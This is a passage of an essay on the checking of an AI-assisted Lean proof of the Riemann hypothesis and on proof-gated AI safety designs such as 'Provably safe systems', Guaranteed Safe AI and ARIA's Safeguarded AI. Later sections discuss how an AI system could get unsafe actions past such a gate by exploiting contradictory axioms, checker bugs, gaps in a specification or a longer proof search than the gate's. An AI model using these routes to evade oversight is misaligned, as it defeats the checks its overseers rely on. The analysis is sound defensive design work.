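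Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of it: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.

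The statement comes from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof is good evidence that the definitions are correct, since known theorems about a badly defined function would probably have been unprovable.

Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. People had looked less closely at these statements. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the three about L-functions were written for the release, and two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If they had also covered real part 0, they would have been false, because some L-functions have infinitely many zeros there.

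### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

Compiling a proof of this size takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules had compiled without error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Their matching results rule out the possibility that the published code differed from the code someone had checked.

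Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. A tampered library could have used the name "riemannZeta" for a different function.

The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One is that equivalent propositions are equal, another governs types in which related elements count as the same, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. Lean lets users mark a missing proof with "sorry" and records this as an additional axiom, so any such gap would have appeared in the list of axioms the theorems use.

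Community members wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements without proofs. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in the checker con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems match the statements in this file. The exported challenge has 51,692 definitions and other declarations, while the exported proof has 1,468,418 and takes up 61.6 GB. Readers who want to know what the theorems mean can ignore everything that appears only in the larger file.

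### The checkers' results

The table combines the results that Sutherland had recorded by 22:05 UTC on 20 November with those in the next day's certification.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Each compiled module | Accepted all of them by about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds, using 80 threads |
| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 threads |
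| lean4lean | Each compiled module | Accepted all of them, though five needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
| Official kernel | The exported proof | Still running at 22:05 on a single thread; accepted by the next day |
| con-ron | The exported proof | The version shipped with Lean 4.36 declined it; accepted by the next day |

Replaying the compiled modules would catch a theorem that a metaprogram had added without the kernel checking it. Checking the export also keeps such metaprograms away from the checker. The other checkers guard against bugs in the official kernel.

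The version of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36 also declined the proof. It did not support one of the type definitions, so it stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof. This is a good way for a checker to fail, and a proof gate should treat it as a refusal. A newer version supported the definition, and Sutherland ran it in its "verified" mode, which matters because an unverified extension would have defeated the purpose of using con-leche.

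Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. These steps would not be fully independent if the model tended to pass off bad proofs as good ones. But the exported file is public, and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can recheck it with nanoda or the official kernel, both of which are older than con-leche and have different authors.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct, and that the answer to all four of Buzzard's questions was yes.

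### Checkers with proofs of their own

The makers of con-leche wanted a proof that their checker never accepts a false theorem, which is stronger evidence than agreement between unverified checkers.

Joachim Breitner first tried a different design, which he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step with a proof in set theory. The modified version handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The attempt led him to build *lean-inductive-models*, his tool for simplifying type definitions, which needs only five basic types: equality, quotients, pairs, the natural numbers and a type with a single element.

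con-leche instead has one correctness proof, which covers every proof that anyone might give it. de Moura writes that Claude produced both the program and its correctness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The correctness proof interprets Lean's type theory in set theory, following a model that Mario Carneiro published in 2019. In outline:

1. The model assigns a set, written [e], to every Lean expression e. The set for a type contains the sets for the objects of that type.
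2. A proposition becomes a set with at most one element. A true proposition has one element, and False is the empty set.
3. A universe, which is a type of types, becomes a set so large that building function types from its members never leads outside it. The model uses inaccessible cardinals to provide sets of this size.
4. Whenever the checker accepts that e has type t, [e] is an element of [t]. Whenever it treats two expressions as equal by definition, they have the same set.
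5. An accepted proof of False would therefore have to be an element of the empty set, so there is no such proof.

This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm without slowing checking down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have a bug, as could the library that handles large numbers. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so running both programs gives good protection.

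The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a kernel bug could have let a faulty proof through. Rechecking the proof with nanoda would make that less likely. As a more independent check, Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a prover that works directly in set theory. This would provide a Lean kernel verified outside Lean, much as Candle is verified in HOL4. It would also make it possible to translate Lean proofs about arithmetic into set theory, though they leave open whether this would be practical.

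### The assumption that every checker shares

con-leche's correctness proof also assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent. This is not carelessness. If con-leche accepts everything that follows from Lean's rules, a proof in Lean that it never accepts False, with no further assumption, would amount to a proof by Lean of its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean can give such a proof only if it is inconsistent.

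According to the certification, the guarantee for con-leche and con-ron is "relative to set theory" and addresses concerns about flaws in Lean's logic. It covers any flaw peculiar to type theory. For example, a bad rule for nested types would have no justification in the model, so the correctness proof would fail. But the guarantee doesn't rule out a contradiction in set theory itself.

The set theory is ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, here called ZFC∞. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into type theory and back. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, uses this result to reassure mathematicians that they can translate their work in either direction, but a contradiction in one theory would also translate into a contradiction in the other.

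If someone derived a contradiction from ZFC with three inaccessible cardinals, Werner's translation would turn the derivation into a Lean proof of False in which every step followed the rules. All 36 checkers that Breitner counts in the Kernel Arena, including the official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, would accept the proof if they worked correctly. con-leche's correctness theorem would not protect against this, because its assumption would be false.

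More checkers would therefore give no protection against inconsistent axioms, but the verified ones would make it easier to find the cause of a contradiction. If nanoda and the official kernel accepted a proof of False, people would suspect a shared bug. If con-leche and con-ron also accepted it, the axioms would become a much more likely cause.

Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC∞ is. Bresolin and Mamino explain why this is not enough reason to trust Lean's theorems. For example, if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but a proof from that axiom would hardly persuade anyone. They imagine a mathematician who believes ZFC∞ and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. From their theorem about second-order arithmetic, the mathematician can conclude that ZFC∞ also proves the conjecture.

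### Lean without the axiom of choice

Someone worried about these assumptions might first give up the axiom of choice, which Lean lists separately and mathematicians have argued about for more than a century. Carneiro (2026) proves in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that Lean's theory without this axiom is not far weaker than set theory, contrary to what had seemed natural to expect.

The expectation came from how type theory represents sets. A set is a tree whose branches lead to its elements, which are also trees. Most axioms of set theory can be proved for these trees without the axiom of choice, but the axiom of replacement is harder. It states that if a rule assigns exactly one y to each x in a set, then those ys also form a set. Building the new tree requires a function that produces y from x. The rule supplies only a proof that there is exactly one y, and Lean doesn't normally let a function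 extract an object from a proof. The axiom of choice provides the missing function.

Carneiro found another way to fill the gap. Lean makes an exception for proofs that a descending process must end, because programs need them to define functions by recursion. He uses this kind of recursion to construct ordinals that he can describe but not compute directly. If he can construct all the ordinals, replacement holds and the trees form a model of ZF (ZFC without choice). If he cannot, the construction fails at some ordinal, and the sets below that stage form a model of ZF. In either case, ZF is consistent.

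The formal proof takes about 2,000 lines of Lean. It uses only two universes besides the type of propositions and assumes only the law of excluded middle. Carneiro does not know whether Lean could prove the result without that assumption.

So if ZF were inconsistent, Lean with excluded middle but without choice would be inconsistent too, because it would prove that ZF is consistent and could also verify the derivation of a contradiction in ZF. Removing the axiom of choice from set theory would not have helped either, because Gödel showed in the 1930s that ZFC is consistent if ZF is.

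### What would be left of the Riemann hypothesis

If ZFC∞ is false but consistent, the Riemann hypothesis is still true. This is because it is equivalent to a universal arithmetical statement. Jeffrey Lagarias published a simple version in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every positive whole number n,

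σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · log H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. If some n violated the inequality, calculating both sides to enough decimal places would confirm it. The argument also relies on Lagarias's equivalence, but the proof of that equivalence uses only ordinary analysis and number theory.

The twin prime conjecture lacks this protection. It means that, for each number, a search for a larger pair of twin primes will succeed, and a consistent theory can prove a false claim of that kind. A Lean proof of it would therefore require more trust in the axioms than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does.

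If ZFC∞ turned out to be inconsistent, the checkers' verdicts would no longer be evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. The argument might still be sound, and mathematicians would want to know whether it could do without the axioms that had failed. They could start by counting the universes it uses. Lean's list of axioms doesn't show this, but a program could trace it through the exported file. According to Carneiro, Lean's theory with n + 2 universes and choice is strong enough to interpret ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. If the contradiction needed many inaccessible cardinals and the proof used only a few universes, the proof could remain valid without changes.

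If the contradiction could be derived using only the universes that the proof uses, mathematicians would have to rework the proof in a weaker theory. They could remove the axiom of choice without finding each use of it, because Gödel's argument also shows that any statement of arithmetic provable in ZFC is provable in ZF. Inaccessible cardinals cannot be removed this way, because ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, a universal arithmetical statement that ZFC alone cannot prove unless ZFC is inconsistent. Mathematicians would therefore have to examine how the proof uses its large sets.

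*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components. The arithmetical part shows that certain sums over primes stay below a bound throughout ranges of arbitrarily large numbers. It relies on theta lifts, Galois representations from automorphic forms, and bounds for Galois cohomology. The analytic part shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would break the bound. A symmetry of the function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2.

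A kernel checked the analytic part separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption, so that part is a sensible place to begin. It deals with particular functions of a complex variable, which second-order arithmetic can usually represent as sets of natural numbers.

The arithmetical part would probably take much longer. Mathlib's theorems are as general as possible, often covering types in any universe, so anyone writing the proof in a weaker theory would have to restate each one for the particular fields, groups and representations the argument needs. Colin McLarty's work gives some reason for optimism. Alexander Grothendieck's account of cohomology originally used universes as large as inaccessible cardinals, but McLarty has shown that its theorems need only finite-order arithmetic. That theory is far weaker than ZFC and about as strong as higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light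 and Candle.

If the Riemann hypothesis has a proof at that level, Candle could check it, and a contradiction involving inaccessible cardinals would no longer matter. Such a proof would be worth finding even before a contradiction turned up, because it would give people who doubt the larger cardinals a reason to accept the theorem.

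## Admitting AI systems and actions on the strength of a proof

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a proof of safety that a simple program can check. A computer would run a system, or carry out an action it proposed, only if the proof passed. These proposals scale up the chemical plant's proof gate, and most of the debate about them concerns how accurately anyone can describe the world. A designer can protect such a gate against inconsistent axioms, though every protection has a drawback.

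### The original proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical devices. A DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, and the chips in a data centre would run only programs that had one. An AI system could write the program and the proof but not the checker. People would then have to understand only the specification and a checker a few hundred lines long.

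They choose ZFC as the logic because it can express all of mainstream mathematics. They point to the proof system Metamath, whose checker takes 300 lines of Python. Their main argument is that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. This assumes that ZFC is consistent. If it isn't, even a very simple program could prove false safety claims once someone gave it the contradiction.

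They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement true in every model of the axioms has a proof. The conclusion is right for a computer with finitely many states, since checking every state amounts to a proof. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more states than the observable universe has atoms, so the proof may be too long to write down. The argument fails for statements about all natural numbers. If PA is consistent, then "PA is consistent" has no proof in PA, even though there is no contradiction to find.

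Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become much better at finding proofs, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that it has. The same skill helps an AI system find contradictions in axioms and bugs in proof checkers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The paper ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the lowest rank is having none, followed by black-box simulators, then models that experts have audited, and the highest is specifications that hold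 in every possible world.

| Proposal | Logic | Checker | Model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | ZFC | A short program that people write and understand | Formal models of hardware, devices and attackers |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | No single logic; specifications may use logics of time and probability | Anything that gives a sound numerical guarantee, including a formal proof checker | An explicit model that includes its own uncertainty |
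| Safeguarded AI, as of 2026 | A common language for many kinds of model, still in development | A small trusted checker, fast enough for many AI agents to use at once | Models that people and AI agents write together and people audit |

### Safeguarded AI in 2025 and 2026

The last row describes a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and should finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. It hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI systems may act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their output.

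ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems, because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into verification tools. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

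Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers know exactly what rules a program follows. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software such as the operating-system kernel seL4 has already held up when testers attacked real systems that used it, including a helicopter.

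The programme's tools are to include a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof. Ammann describes every stored theorem as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". That qualification is accurate but leaves open what a system should do if the checker or the axioms fail. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the proof certificates will show that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification, so the certificates also depend on the world model.

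### Why critics worry more about the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, he argues, software would rarely have good enough data about starting conditions. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander, whose engineers verified that its software would run as designed but had no proof that the lander would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

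In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the proposals need something comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's concern that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

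*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be imprecise as long as it is true. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, the plant's model could allow a reaction to run at any speed within a range. If the proof covers the whole range and the true speed lies within it, the pressure stays below the limit.

This is a good reply where engineers know enough to choose the range, as they often do in a chemical plant. It works much less well for a DNA synthesiser, because a model loose enough to be certainly true of human biology might be unable to rule out harm from almost any molecule, and the gate would then refuse nearly everything. A commenter on the same post calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee.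 The second point seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, correctly, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They argue less convincingly that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. Such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can inspect.

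They also give a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. A controller can therefore rely more on a short guarantee that it renews often than on a long one.

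The specification can also fail. The plant's controller could keep the pressure below its limit by venting poisonous gas, and the proof of Safe(*a*) would still be correct. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that general ideas such as "harm" are very hard to define formally, and that an AI system may exploit any gap between the definition and what people meant. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Supporters and critics therefore largely agree that these are the parts people need to examine most carefully.

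*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) raises a more theoretical objection, arguing that no algorithm can certify every general AI system correctly, completely and in a reasonable time. This follows largely from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs compute. But a gate doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any system submitted without a proof, although this means rejecting some safe ones.

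The critics seem right that the world model and the specification are more likely to fail than the axioms. Mathematicians have used Peano arithmetic for more than a century, while engineers might write a model of a plant in a few months. But an inaccurate model usually causes trouble only where the plant differs from it, whereas contradictory axioms can yield a proof for admitting any system or action.

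A world model can also be inconsistent. Suppose one team specifies that pump 1 never moves more than 5 litres a second, and another specifies that it always moves at least 6. Anyone who combines the two descriptions can prove every setting safe, even if ZFC is consistent. Such contradictions are more likely when many AI agents write parts of a model separately. An easy precaution is to require one worked example, a complete set of values for a simulated run that satisfies every assumption. No such example exists for the two descriptions of pump 1. A valid example shows that the assumptions don't contradict one another, but not that they describe the real plant.

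### Recording what each approval depends on

A designer could improve the plant's basic gate in several steps. The design below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

The first step is to record, for every approval, the axioms behind the proof and the versions of the checker, world model and specification. If any of these turns out to be faulty, operators can then revoke the approvals that relied on it.

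Such a record is especially useful if the system saves its results. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could remember which proofs it has checked, so that checking doesn't slow it down. A false approval could then stay in memory even after someone had removed the bad axiom. Making each approval expire after, say, 24 hours would limit this problem. Tegmark and Omohundro propose something similar for whole AI systems, which would stop running unless they kept receiving fresh digital tokens. With expiring approvals, the system would have to recheck proofs regularly, and the plant would have to stop if the checker was out of service for too long.

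Operators may have to act before anyone knows which axiom is false. Suppose a contradiction uses axioms A, B and C. An approval whose proof uses all three is worthless as evidence, so operators should revoke it. An approval whose proof uses only A and B may still be correct. If the axioms behind it are consistent and include basic arithmetic, Safe(*a*) is true even if A is false. A cautious operator would suspend this approval too until mathematicians had studied the contradiction, but could keep it if stopping would itself be dangerous.

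### Accepting only the theory an action needs

Next, the gate could limit which axioms a proof may use, with stricter limits for actions that are harder to undo.

| Action | Time needed to undo it | Strongest theory the gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Move a valve by up to 2% | Seconds | ZFC |
| Start a new batch | Hours | PA |
| Release the tank's contents | Impossible | Elementary arithmetic |

A contradiction that needed the axioms of set theory could then justify moving a valve slightly, but not emptying the tank. The AI system that proposes an action would do the extra work of finding a proof from weaker axioms, and the gate would only have to check which axioms the proof used.

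The drawback is that some safe actions can't be proved safe in the weaker theory, and others have much longer proofs there. Many control proofs would change little, because they use a simple invariant and induction on the steps of a run. The limits also have to apply to the combined effect of several actions. Otherwise, a system could open a valve completely through fifty movements of 2%, each with its own proof from ZFC.

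Replacing the gate's own software affects every later decision, so this action should have the strictest limit. But a controller that approves its successor by relying on the successor's future proofs needs a reflection principle, and therefore a stronger theory. The designer could avoid this conflict by leaving such replacements to people.

### Searching for a proof of danger

The bare gate looks only for proofs of safety. An improved gate would also spend a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes, searching for a proof that the proposed setting is unsafe. If it found only a proof that the setting is unsafe, it would refuse the setting. If it had proofs of both safety and unsafety, the axioms or the checker would be faulty, so the gate would stop accepting any proofs and switch to a default action. A separate program would search continuously for a proof of False.

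Often the best way to search for a proof of danger is to run the simulation on many inputs, because a run that exceeds the pressure limit is such a proof and is easy to check. The gate should also compare the simulation with the plant. If the plant's pressure differs from the prediction, the model or a sensor is wrong. If the simulation reaches a state that a theorem ruled out, the fault lies in the axioms, the checker or the theorem's formal statement.

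The search takes time and creates a new way to attack the plant, since anyone who knows a contradiction could submit it and force a shutdown. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise a similar risk in hardware that disables itself when it detects tampering. A forced shutdown is usually much better than letting the attacker choose the valve settings.

The search will miss a contradiction if the shortest proof of it is too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a trillion attempts per second, a program would need about 300 trillion years to try every string of length 20. A good prover searches much more selectively, but that means leaving most possible proofs unexamined.

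Nor can the designer calculate a budget that is always large enough:

1. For any program *p*, let T be Robinson's arithmetic, Q, plus the axiom "*p* never halts".
2. If *p* halts, Q can prove this by tracing the run, so T is inconsistent. If *p* never halts, T's axioms are all true, so T is consistent.
3. Suppose there were a computable rule that gave, for every theory, a length within which any contradiction must appear.
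4. We could then find out whether *p* halts by searching all of T's proofs up to that length. Alan Turing showed that no program can settle this question for every *p*, so there is no such rule.

The AI system that proposes actions may also search for longer than the gate. If it spends a week looking for proofs and the gate spends ten minutes looking for contradictions, the AI system is more likely to find a contradiction first. Limiting the length of safety proofs would help, because a short proof cannot use a contradiction that takes a very long derivation to reach. As with finite consistency statements, this protects only against failures that a reasonably short run would reveal. The limit would also exclude some valid proofs.

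### The default action

Engineers have to choose the default before anything goes wrong, and they should justify it without relying on the axioms that may have failed. Switching everything off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. In the plant, the default might be to close the feed valve and run the cooling at full power, which engineers can test directly.

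The default also has to remain available. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design called black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller may act only if a simpler controller could still recover afterwards. The advanced controller's actions therefore need checking only over a short period of at least two time steps. The plant's gate could require a proof that closing the feed would still work after the next valve change. Because the period is short, a calculation with bounded quantities might be enough, without strong axioms.

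This check protects the plant if the gate later discovers a contradiction or the model fails. It excludes some efficient settings from which the backup could not recover, and any false alarm may ruin a batch. If a contradiction goes unnoticed, the gate will never switch to the default. A mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure would still work, because it does not depend on the gate.

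### Playing chicken and the order of the list

The choice of default also matters for agents that decide what to do by proving what would follow from each action. One such agent has a theory T, a list of possible actions and a limit on the length of proofs. It decides in two stages:

1. It goes through the list in order. For each action, it searches for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately.
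2. If it finds no such proof, it searches for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", and takes the action with the best result.

The first stage, known as "playing chicken", solves a problem with the second. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. In classical logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof that it won't take the $10 could therefore lead it to conclude that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and so to take the $5, which would make the proof's conclusion true.

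If T proves that the agent won't take the $10, the first stage makes the agent take it. The agent's computation is finite, so T also proves that the agent takes the $10, which makes T inconsistent. If T is consistent, then no proof that the agent won't take the $10 exists, and the first stage never determines the agent's action.

If T is inconsistent, the result is quite different:

1. T proves every statement, including "I will not take the first action on the list".
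2. That proof is only a few lines longer than the shortest contradiction, so the agent finds it if its limit is high enough.
3. The agent takes the first action, without considering what the action will do or looking at any other.

The order of the list therefore determines how the agent fails. If a programmer lists the plant's actions alphabetically as "add catalyst", "close feed" and "hold steady", a contradiction will make the agent add catalyst at every decision. If "close feed" comes first, the same contradiction will shut the reaction down.

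A designer should put the default action first and make the agent raise an alarm whenever the first stage chooses an action, since with a correct prover this happens only if T is inconsistent. The agent must also finish its search for each action before starting the next, because if it searched for all of them at once, it would take whichever action had the shortest proof. The first stage should allow slightly longer proofs than the second. Otherwise, the proof of a contradiction might be too long for the first stage to find but short enough to produce false predictions in the second.

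The rule requires a search for every action before each normal decision, and all of these searches fail. It also gives no protection against a contradiction whose proof is too long for either stage to find.

### How much extra checkers help

The improved gate could also require several checkers to accept each proof. Suppose a bad proof reaches *k* checkers. Let *q* be the chance that a fault they all share lets it through. If that doesn't happen, let *p* be the chance that any one of them wrongly accepts it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

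*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*k*.

For illustration, let *p* be 0.001 and *q* be 0.00001.

| Checkers | Chance that all accept the bad proof | Roughly | Part due to the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00100999 | 1 in 990 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.00001099999 | 1 in 90,900 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.00001000100 | 1 in 99,990 | 99.99% |

The second checker makes the risk about 92 times smaller, but the third reduces it by only another 9%. No number of checkers can bring it below the shared failure rate of 1 in 100,000. With two checkers, halving that rate would reduce the risk by about 45%, much more than adding a third checker would.

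Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for two redundant components that fail independently, which multiplies their failure rates. With these numbers, the result would be 1 in a million, about eleven times too low. They state the assumption of independence, but proof checkers often don't satisfy it. Two checkers may contain the same copied code, and all the Lean checkers follow the same type theory, so none of them would detect a contradiction in that theory. The calculation also covers only accidental errors, not an AI system that searches for a proof every checker will wrongly accept.

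If *q* includes every fault that the checkers cannot detect, it also includes errors in the world model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has an error that makes an approved setting dangerous. With one checker, the total risk is about 1.1%, and a second checker reduces it only to about 1.0%. The plant's owners would then do better to spend money on sensors, tests of the model and a mechanical relief valve. If they were mainly worried about inconsistent axioms, they could instead ask for a second proof in a weaker theory, which might be consistent even if the stronger one is not.
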